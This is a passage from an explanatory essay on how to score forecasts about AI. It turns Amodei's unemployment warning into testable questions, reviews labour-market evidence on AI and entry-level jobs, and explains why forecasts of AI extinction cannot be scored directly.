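A scoring rule rewards both at once. The most common is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for either score.

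| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It worsens to 0.25 if she reports 90%, and to 0.30 if she claims certainty. If the Brier score used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating.

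Public debate is more like the rule without the squaring, because it can reward people for claiming certainty. In a discussion of the CIA's search for Osama bin Laden, the political scientist Robert Axelrod told Tetlock that an analyst who says 100% and is right becomes "the go-to person". The logarithmic score, a kind of rule Tetlock compares to capital punishment, is the harshest remedy because one wrong claim of certainty permanently ruins a forecaster's average.

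The choice of scoring rule matters most for unlikely disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance gets 0.9998. These scores are almost the same, even though a 1% chance might have justified a great deal of precaution and a 0.01% chance very little. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 4.6 and 9.2. Neither rule helps with forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

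Bosse and colleagues scored AI models from late 2025 on almost 1,500 questions, of which 29% resolved as yes. The best model had a Brier score of 0.134. Forecasting 29% for every question would have scored about 0.21.

### "Could", "may" and "likely"

A forecast needs a number to be scored, and most public claims about AI use words instead. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to the Wall Street Journal article, a State Department official asked the CIA analyst Sherman Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

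*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines older psychology studies into a table of the probabilities people attach to words like these. On average, readers put "could be" at 47%, "may" at just under 50% and "likely" at 66%. Readers disagree about the weaker words more than the averages suggest. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review of 20 studies in which readers of "possible" split into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%, so hardly anyone was close to the average of 37%. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) reports a quiz in which people chose the more probable of two phrases. They divided almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen".

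People agree more closely on what "likely" means, at least in the abstract. In a University of Illinois exercise with 2,091 responses, the middle half of answers for "likely" fell between 65% and 75%. Official scales define the word more loosely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "likely" means 66–100%, and NATO, where it means 60–90%.

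People agree less about what "likely" means when it describes a real danger. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche, possibly because some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. The voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI extinction was "likely" may have been thinking the same way.

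"Could" also makes quantities harder to interpret, as in the claim that AI "could wipe out half" of some group of jobs. Juanchich et al. describe experiments in which people asked what was "possible" most often picked an outcome at the extreme end of the range. "Half" may therefore be the speaker's worst case rather than a best guess. Readers easily miss this distinction. Three days after Axios published Amodei's warning, Harrison (2025), in *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI "would" wipe out 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs.

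A speaker who says jobs "could" vanish, without giving a number, can decide after the fact whether "could" meant 5% or 47%. That choice changes the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. If the jobs survive, the 5% reading scores 0.0025 and the 47% reading scores 0.22, barely better than a coin toss. If the jobs vanish, the scores are 0.90 and 0.28, so the 47% reading does better.

### Four kinds of claim

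Clearly worded claims aren't all testable in the same way. The Axios article about Amodei contains four kinds of claims, and waiting until 2030 would settle only one kind.

| Kind of claim | Example from the article | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the present | CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, cut 500 jobs, or 5% of its workforce | Check the company's records |
| Causal claim | AI was a reason for the cuts | Estimate how many jobs it would have cut without AI |
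| Dated forecast | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Wait, then look up the rate |
| Value judgement | AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming | Argue about it, since no data source can settle it |

People easily move from reporting that a company cited AI for job cuts to claiming that AI caused them. It is a matter of record that CrowdStrike mentioned AI when it announced its cuts. But a company that wants to reduce costs has a reason to prefer an explanation that makes it sound modern, so its statement is weak evidence about the cause. A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

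Facts can affect value judgements. If unemployment never rises, the case for a duty to warn about it looks weaker. But two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about what AI companies owe the public.

A claim can also be conditional, like Briggs's 9% estimate. If productivity never rises as much as he assumed, the estimate is neither right nor wrong, and a forecasting site would cancel the question without scoring anyone's forecast.

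### Amodei's warning as three questions

On 28 May 2025, Axios reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Axios gave no data series for measuring these outcomes and no probability, so anyone testing the claim has to supply both.

The natural choice of series is the official unemployment rate, published monthly in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). It counts people who have no job and are looking for one, as a share of everyone who is working or looking. The choice matters because Amodei's other phrase, about a future in which "20% of people don't have jobs", was already true if taken literally. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), 59.3% of the adult population had jobs in November 2026, so about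 41% didn't. Most of them were retired, studying or otherwise not looking for work.

Three questions cover most of what he said.

| | Question | It resolves as yes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does unemployment reach the range? | The seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate, as first published, is 10.0% or higher for any month from June 2025 to May 2030 | It misses people who give up looking for work |
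| 2 | Do half of the entry-level jobs go? | The share of people aged 22–27 in managerial, professional or office jobs is at most half as high in the year to May 2030 as in the year to May 2025, in the same official survey of households | Age is only a stand-in for "entry-level" |
| 3 | If the answer to question 1 is yes, is AI the cause? | Most members of a panel of labour economists, chosen now, judge that at least half of the rise would not have happened without AI | It depends on opinion |

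The words "as first published" prevent disputes over later revisions, which can be large in labour statistics. In its latest monthly report, the bureau cut its estimate of the jobs employers added in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. If a shutdown stops data collection for a month, that month is excluded. The 10% threshold is the bottom of Amodei's range, which is the most lenient reading of his prediction.

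Questions 1 and 2 have to be separate because the job losses in the warning would not account for the full range of unemployment it predicts. In November 2026 there were 6.9 million unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million. Raising the unemployment rate to 10% would take about 10 million more. If all of them had lost entry-level white-collar jobs, and those were half of all such jobs, there would have to have been about 20 million such jobs to begin with. For 20% unemployment, there would have to have been about 55 million, a third of all the jobs in the country. Unemployment of 20% would therefore require heavy losses well beyond entry-level office work.

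Question 1 could also resolve as yes for reasons unrelated to AI. Since the official monthly series began in 1948, the unemployment rate has reached 10% in 1982–83, in 2009 and during the pandemic in 2020. The question covers the 42 months from December 2026 to May 2030, and about 15% of all 42-month periods since 1948 include a month at 10% or above. Even someone certain that AI will take no jobs should therefore not give yes a probability near zero.

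### Why the rate may be settled and the cause may not

The bureau will publish the May rate in June 2030, which will settle question 1. Question 3 might stay open for years, because every rule for attributing the rise to AI has a flaw. Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI means trusting the employers, and it misses the people they never hired because of AI. Comparing occupations with high and low exposure to AI is better, and economists already do this with current data, but a rise in interest rates that hit software companies hardest would produce much the same pattern as job losses from AI.

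AI could also raise unemployment if investment in it collapsed, which is the opposite of what Amodei described. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits massive investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month. If that investment collapsed, people would lose their jobs because of AI, although no AI would be doing their work. The resolution criteria should specify now whether such losses count, and under Amodei's wording they shouldn't.

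The panel in question 3 is based on an idea that Tetlock credits to Drazen Prelec of MIT. When no direct measurement exists, forecasters predict what a group of experts will conclude. This gives the question a date and a definite answer, but the answer is still the panel's opinion, which can be wrong. Question 3 is therefore less rigorous than question 1, though it is closer to what people really want to know.

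A "no" on question 1 wouldn't rule out job losses from AI either. Suppose 10 million people lost their jobs to AI and all of them gave up looking for work. The unemployment rate would rise only from 4.0% to about 4.2%, because people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The share of adults with jobs would fall from 59.3% to about 56%, so it makes sense to track that figure too, ideally for people aged 25 to 54 to keep retirement from distorting it.

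The latest figures show a mild version of this problem. Unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. According to Rainey, the economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" because few idle people are left to hire. None of this shows that the low rate masks job losses caused by AI, but a low rate can't rule them out.

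### Where the warning stands

The early end of Amodei's range, one year, passed in May 2026, and six months later unemployment is less than half of the 10% he mentioned. The forecast as a whole is still open. Suppose someone had given it a 50% chance in 2025, spread evenly over the period between one and five years. Six of those 48 months have now passed without a spike, which should lower the probability only to about 47%. Someone who expected a gradual climb should have lowered it by more, since there is no sign of one. But that expectation fits the original article less well, because the article described mass replacement "almost overnight".

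Amodei has since changed his emphasis. According to Fortune, he stood by the warning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His Jevons argument that May is close to the opposite forecast, because it implies that many jobs will be exposed to AI but few workers will be displaced. Unemployment of 10% would count against that argument, while 4% would fit it well.

Forecasters are supposed to change their minds, and in Tetlock's tournaments those who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, though Popper might have suspected that a revision was an attempt to rescue a failing theory. If each revision replaced the original deadline, a speaker who repeats "one to five years" every January could never be wrong. The fair procedure is to score each version for the time it stood and to keep the original deadline for the original claim.

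## What do the job data show so far, and what can they not show?

No official statistic records whether AI took a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs, hires and layoffs, but it doesn't ask employers who or what does the work afterwards. So economists either compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI or add up the layoffs that employers blame on AI. Neither method has shown losses anywhere near the scale of Amodei's warning, but the comparisons show a growing problem for people starting their careers.

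### The 19% gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Their main measure of exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that count. Software developers and customer service representatives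 fall in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks in the second least exposed.

The data show no widespread job loss among workers of all ages combined. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, they would have had about 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had about 89, which is about 19% fewer.

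Less-exposed young workers are used to estimate what would have happened without AI, so anything that hurts all young workers equally, such as a weak economy, does not affect the comparison. Older workers provide a second check. If demand had collapsed for what programmers and call centres produce, employment of experienced workers in those occupations should have fallen too, but employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

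The 19% is a relative gap, not a count of lost jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in less-exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the age group had lost two jobs overall. The gap corresponds to 12 "missing" jobs because the more exposed group would have grown from 57 to 63 if it had matched the growth rate of the less-exposed group. Some young people who would have become programmers presumably took less-exposed jobs instead, which widens the gap by both shrinking the first group and enlarging the second.

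Workers of this age also held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Even 12 missing jobs for every 100 young workers would be less than 1% of all jobs, so total employment could look healthy despite a large gap for this group.

Almost all of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed are not leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than before. If AI is the reason for the drop in hiring, it is still job displacement, but it doesn't show up in layoff counts.

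On the simpler measure, the gap has widened by four percentage points since July 2025, from 15% to 19%. The main figure in the 2025 version of the study, 13%, is not directly comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the simpler measure because it needs no modelling choices. They also report that improving their data processing changed the firm-adjusted estimates more than the simple ones, which is a reason to trust the original 13% less.

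Another result links the gap to AI specifically. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to Claude entirely or work on it with Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to hand tasks over went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use had no such association, and among workers over 40 it went with slightly higher employment.

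### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The table gives their estimates after adjusting for some of the other possible explanations. The figures differ a little from the 19% because the table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

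| Adjusting for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

*The period is November 2022 to June 2026. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.*

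Interest rates are the most popular alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the early studies, describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI.

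The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for the difference leaves the gap unchanged. This evidence is not conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected software firms in 2022. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against rates as the explanation. Rates may still affect hiring in general, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weak figures to elevated rates and inflation.

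Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation for the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Thirteen of those 30 points could be a correction. But relative employment had already returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards. The results also barely change when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, where over-hiring was most notorious and where a 2022 tax change made software development more expensive.

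That answers the simplest version of the over-hiring explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole decline since ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. Charts that start in November 2022 therefore overstate AI's effect in 2023.

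Trade policy is harder to assess because the study has no control for it. The Brookings review lists tariff exposure as one way AI-exposed occupations may differ from others. Tariffs are unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, three months after the large tariff increases that April. They could have helped widen the gap since then if nervous employers cut junior hiring first. But tariffs most affect companies that make or sell goods, and it isn't obvious why they would reduce a warehouse's jobs for young customer service staff but not for young stock clerks.

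Remote work may make employers less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result with ADP's records. They also find the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

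Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference. It halves the gap, and what remains could be chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' job prospects, perhaps the pandemic's disruption of their schooling. Or AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The gap also appears among occupations where few people have degrees, which supports the AI explanation, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

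It is also unclear whether the gap exists outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey's confidence interval included zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of that difference. The data therefore support a claim about young people in office industries much better than one about young workers in general.

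The gap is concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks to AI, and it has kept widening, so it is likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the fully adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect and with one as large as the headline gap.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for disruption across the whole labour market by tracking the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. It compares how fast the mix has changed since ChatGPT with how fast it changed after the arrival of office computers and the internet. A common measure of such a change adds up the absolute changes in every occupation's share and halves the total. If clerks fall from 10% to 8% of workers, nurses rise from 5% to 7% and nothing else changes, the measure is 2%.

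Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the researchers behind the measure, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have worked in exposed jobs. The latest edition came out on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of jobs had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

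This result is compatible with the 19% gap. In the ADP sample, the exposed share of young workers' jobs fell by about five percentage points. Since young workers hold about 7% of all jobs, that would move only about four in every thousand workers from one part of the mix to another. The researchers say their method could miss a small disruption to the job market but would certainly detect a severe one.

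Data on the mix of occupations and on unemployed people's previous jobs could also miss some larger effects of AI. If a firm replaced its junior lawyers with AI and hired the same number of senior ones, the share of workers who are lawyers would stay the same. If every occupation shrank by a tenth, the mix wouldn't change, although unemployment would soar. And a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so she can't be counted among the unemployed from jobs exposed to AI.

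The choice of exposure measure also matters, because measures of what AI could do often disagree with measures of what people use it for. According to the Brookings review, several clerical occupations rank high on potential use but low on actual use. Even a correct exposure score covers only single tasks, while most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together, as the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a passage quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

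Studies using different data and measures have produced very different results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, classified 321 occupations by actual use of Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in heavily exposed occupations. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap in young people's employment but little difference in base pay.

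Some of this disagreement comes from averaging. A loss confined to people in their early twenties can disappear in the average for a whole occupation, and the household survey has too few young people in each occupation to measure it well. The wage result is more puzzling because Edlich and Slok found the steepest declines among service workers and the lowest paid, whom most people wouldn't expect AI to affect first. Pay for the lowest paid had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal could look like an effect of AI.

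### Layoffs, hires and jobless claims

Official employment figures cover the whole country, but they aren't detailed enough to isolate the effect of AI. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which Xinhua describes as lacklustre compared with previous years. The monthly count sorts jobs by industry rather than by occupation or age, so it can't separate a bank's junior analysts from its branch managers. The industries that lost the most jobs in November don't suggest that AI was the cause. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, Rainey reports, while financial activities, which include a lot of office work exposed to AI, lost 5,000. A shortage of workers may explain much of the slow growth, since the labour force shrank by a million over the year.

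The bureau also asks employers each month how many people they hired and laid off. American employers lay off roughly 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, because firms constantly close, shrink and reorganise. If AI caused half a million extra layoffs a month, the rise would be obvious in these figures, but 20,000 extra would raise the total by little more than 1%, which would be hard to tell from normal variation.

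Claims for unemployment benefits are published weekly, so they are the earliest sign of mass layoffs. But people who have never worked usually can't claim, and failing to get a new job doesn't make someone eligible. Claims are more informative when researchers know the claimants' occupations. A Californian study by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used claims data and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is one of the few signs that people may be losing existing jobs to AI.

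If the ADP results are right, hiring is the official series to watch. In ADP's sample, hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for all ages and at all levels of AI exposure. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. It protects people who already have jobs but makes it harder for others to find one, which is another possible reason for young workers' troubles. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at about 22 and depend heavily on new openings. But a general slowdown can't easily explain why hiring fell further for young people in exposed occupations, or why a similar gap appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree.

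### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November, up 71% from October, and 692,510 for the first 11 months of the year. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of November's cuts (28%) and 142,393 of the 11-month total (21%), according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

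In the same period a year earlier, employers blamed AI for 6,280 of the 54,694 job cuts they announced, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). So the cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%, but AI hasn't produced a general wave of layoffs, since announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%.

The 28% is a share of announced cuts, and most layoffs are never announced. The cuts blamed on AI equal about 1.3% of layoffs in November and 0.8% for the year to date, based on 1.6 million layoffs a month. This comparison is rough because the announced cuts are plans rather than actual layoffs. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the report partly because the report doesn't separate out layoffs that are due soon.

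One company, Procter & Gamble, may account for most of the November jump in job cuts blamed on AI. That month it said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. However, the jobs will go over several years, and some may go through retirement.

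A few large announcements also make the series very volatile. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings are too large to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace people. The change in which employers cite AI may be more informative than the totals. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says the latest announcements came from consumer-goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies".

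Employers have good reasons to blame AI for more layoffs than it causes. Investors keep asking executives how AI will save money, and the Brookings review observes that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. A company can also cut jobs because of AI without AI doing the work, as when it lays off recruiters to pay for computer chips. Challenger said in April that money for certain roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

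Employers also have reasons to blame AI too rarely. AI is unpopular, and a company that tells customers and remaining staff that software is replacing people invites bad publicity. It can call the same decision a restructuring, which was the most common reason employers gave in November 2025, with 20,217 cuts. More importantly, a manager who decides not to replace a departing junior employee makes no announcement. Since the ADP data suggest that most of the adjustment is happening through reduced hiring, the count could overstate AI layoffs and still miss most of the jobs lost to AI.

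### Layoffs against data centres

Goldman Sachs has tried to compare AI job losses with gains. Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, had grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction as a whole. In June, the construction estimate was 212,000.

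It makes no sense to subtract one number from the other and conclude that AI has created 111,000 jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the first number includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The second is the distance from an estimated trend, so it depends on how the trend is estimated. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. And the people who benefit are not the people who lose out. An electrician in Louisiana may be doing very well out of AI while a graduate in New York can't find work in marketing.

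Goldman counted about 1,200 AI-related layoffs in October, close to Challenger's 1,265. Both counts depend on what companies announce, so Goldman's isn't independent confirmation of Challenger's.

Goldman tries to model the effects that announcements miss, and in June it estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is large relative to recent job growth of 71,000 a month, though it is a tiny share of the country's total employment. Goldman sees weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and finds that industries using more AI have had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. Yale found no such relationship, possibly because it mostly compares occupations, while Goldman compares industries. Either comparison could also pick up something else that AI-heavy employers have in common.

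The construction figure supports part of Huang's claim that AI is creating jobs, but not his main argument, that employers will hire more people as AI makes them more productive. Builders are getting work because companies are spending heavily on AI, and they would keep getting it for a while even if the AI turned out to be useless.

### "No effect" or "not yet"?

A stable labour market is consistent both with the view that AI will never eliminate many jobs and with the view that the losses haven't started yet. People who hold the second view can point out that computers and the internet took years or decades to affect economic statistics, and that only 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to the Census Bureau figures in Goldman's note. But no job data could count against their view unless they give a date by which the losses should appear.

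Tying the claim to the level of AI use, rather than to a date, would set a point at which it could be judged. The most informative test would come if AI use kept rising while employers in general started hiring again. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations should then close if the hiring slump caused it, and persist or widen if AI did, especially at the employers that use AI most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already made a crude version of the last comparison by grouping states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. An AI effect would produce this pattern, but states that use a lot of AI also have more technology companies, whose hiring has suffered for other reasons. Comparing individual firms would be better, but firms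 are anonymous in ADP's records. A firm that already plans to shrink may also buy AI to help it do so, which would make AI look like the cause.

A fair test would set its conditions now. For example, it could apply once half of all workplaces use AI and the national hiring rate is back to its 2019 level. If young people's employment in exposed occupations has by then grown as fast as in other occupations, both in a national survey and in ADP's records, it will be hard to defend the claim that the kind of AI those workplaces use has "not yet" caused the job losses it will cause. The claim could still be true of much more capable systems, which would need a separate test.

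The claim that AI has had no effect on jobs would fail if the gap persisted after hiring recovered, appeared clearly in national data and was larger at firms that had adopted AI than at similar firms that hadn't. It would fail more clearly if the losses spread to experienced workers, because a bad year for graduates wouldn't explain those losses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly figures already show faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

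## Why can the extinction claim not be tested directly?

Claims about job loss take a long time to test, but people will be alive to check the results. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to confirm that the extinction claim was true. Testing that claim involves problems that better data wouldn't solve, and waiting wouldn't solve some of them either.

### Only wrong forecasts get a score

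A forecast of extinction can only be scored if people survive, so the lowest forecast will always get the best score. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Hubinger's 10% would score 0.01 in 2036, a forecast of 0.1% would score 0.000001, and a forecast of zero would score 0. The ranking would be the same even if the true risk had been 60% and humanity had been lucky. Even under scoring rules that normally reward honesty, a forecaster would get the best score by saying zero, whatever she believed.

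Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scoring can instead bias forecasters toward overestimating the risk of rare events that leave survivors. Guessing too low is risky because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, while rounding a one-in-a-million risk up to 1% barely worsens the score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, it takes around a hundred million questions to show that the forecaster without this limit is better by the logarithmic score, and around a trillion by the Brier score.

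Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, as people do in a tournament. Roughly 100,000 would then be enough under either scoring rule, but that is still far more than anyone answers. So a forecaster with a superb record on elections could be exaggerating the probability of every rare disaster a thousandfold without noticeably hurting her score, and her record is a poor reason to trust her p(doom).

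Some tournaments try to avoid waiting for the outcome by rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps with extinction forecasts, because once a tournament has published its median estimates, the safest strategy for forecasters in the next one is to guess close to them. Forecasts could then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

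### What a safe year is worth

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has. A safe planet and a very lucky one would look the same to their inhabitants, so some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence of safety. Others disagree and give the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. She could never have observed her own death, but she would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

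This dispute hardly matters for a forecast like Hubinger's, because survival is weak evidence even if it counts in full. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, which gives a 94.9% chance of surviving five years. If the risk is only 0.1% per decade, that chance is 99.95%. Someone who starts out thinking the two views are equally likely and then sees five safe years should give the higher-risk view a probability of 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.9995), or about 48.7%. If survival counts for nothing, that probability stays at 50%. If it counts in full, lowering the probability to 5% would take about 280 safe years.

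Bolder forecasts fail faster.

| Risk claimed for the next ten years | Probability that the claim is right, after five safe years | After ten safe years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 41.4% | 33.4% |
| 90% | 24.0% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

*Each row starts from even odds against a rival claim of 0.1% and spreads both risks evenly over the decade.*

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident enough to belong in the table's bottom rows, but their claim has no date, so the years before somebody builds superintelligence don't test it. Many other worried people also expect the danger to rise as AI improves. If most of a decade's risk falls in its second half, the first five safe years are even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

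A forecast of mass unemployment can fail much sooner. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance that US unemployment will reach 10% by May 2030, and a sceptic gives about 15%, the historical frequency. After three and a half years, someone who started out equally confident in both would have 19% confidence in the pessimist if unemployment had stayed below 10%, and 84% if it hadn't.

The unemployment forecast is easier to test partly because the pessimist gave it such a high probability. A few quiet years would count as little against someone who gave mass unemployment only a 10% chance as they do against Hubinger. But if mass unemployment did happen, people would be around to learn from it. If one person had given an event a 10% chance and another 0.1%, and it happened, an observer who started out undecided between them should be 99% confident in the higher estimate. Extinction would leave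 no observer, so nobody could use the most informative possible result. The unemployment rate also has to pass 5% and 6% on its way to 10%, which gives people some evidence before the deadline.

### Which base rate?

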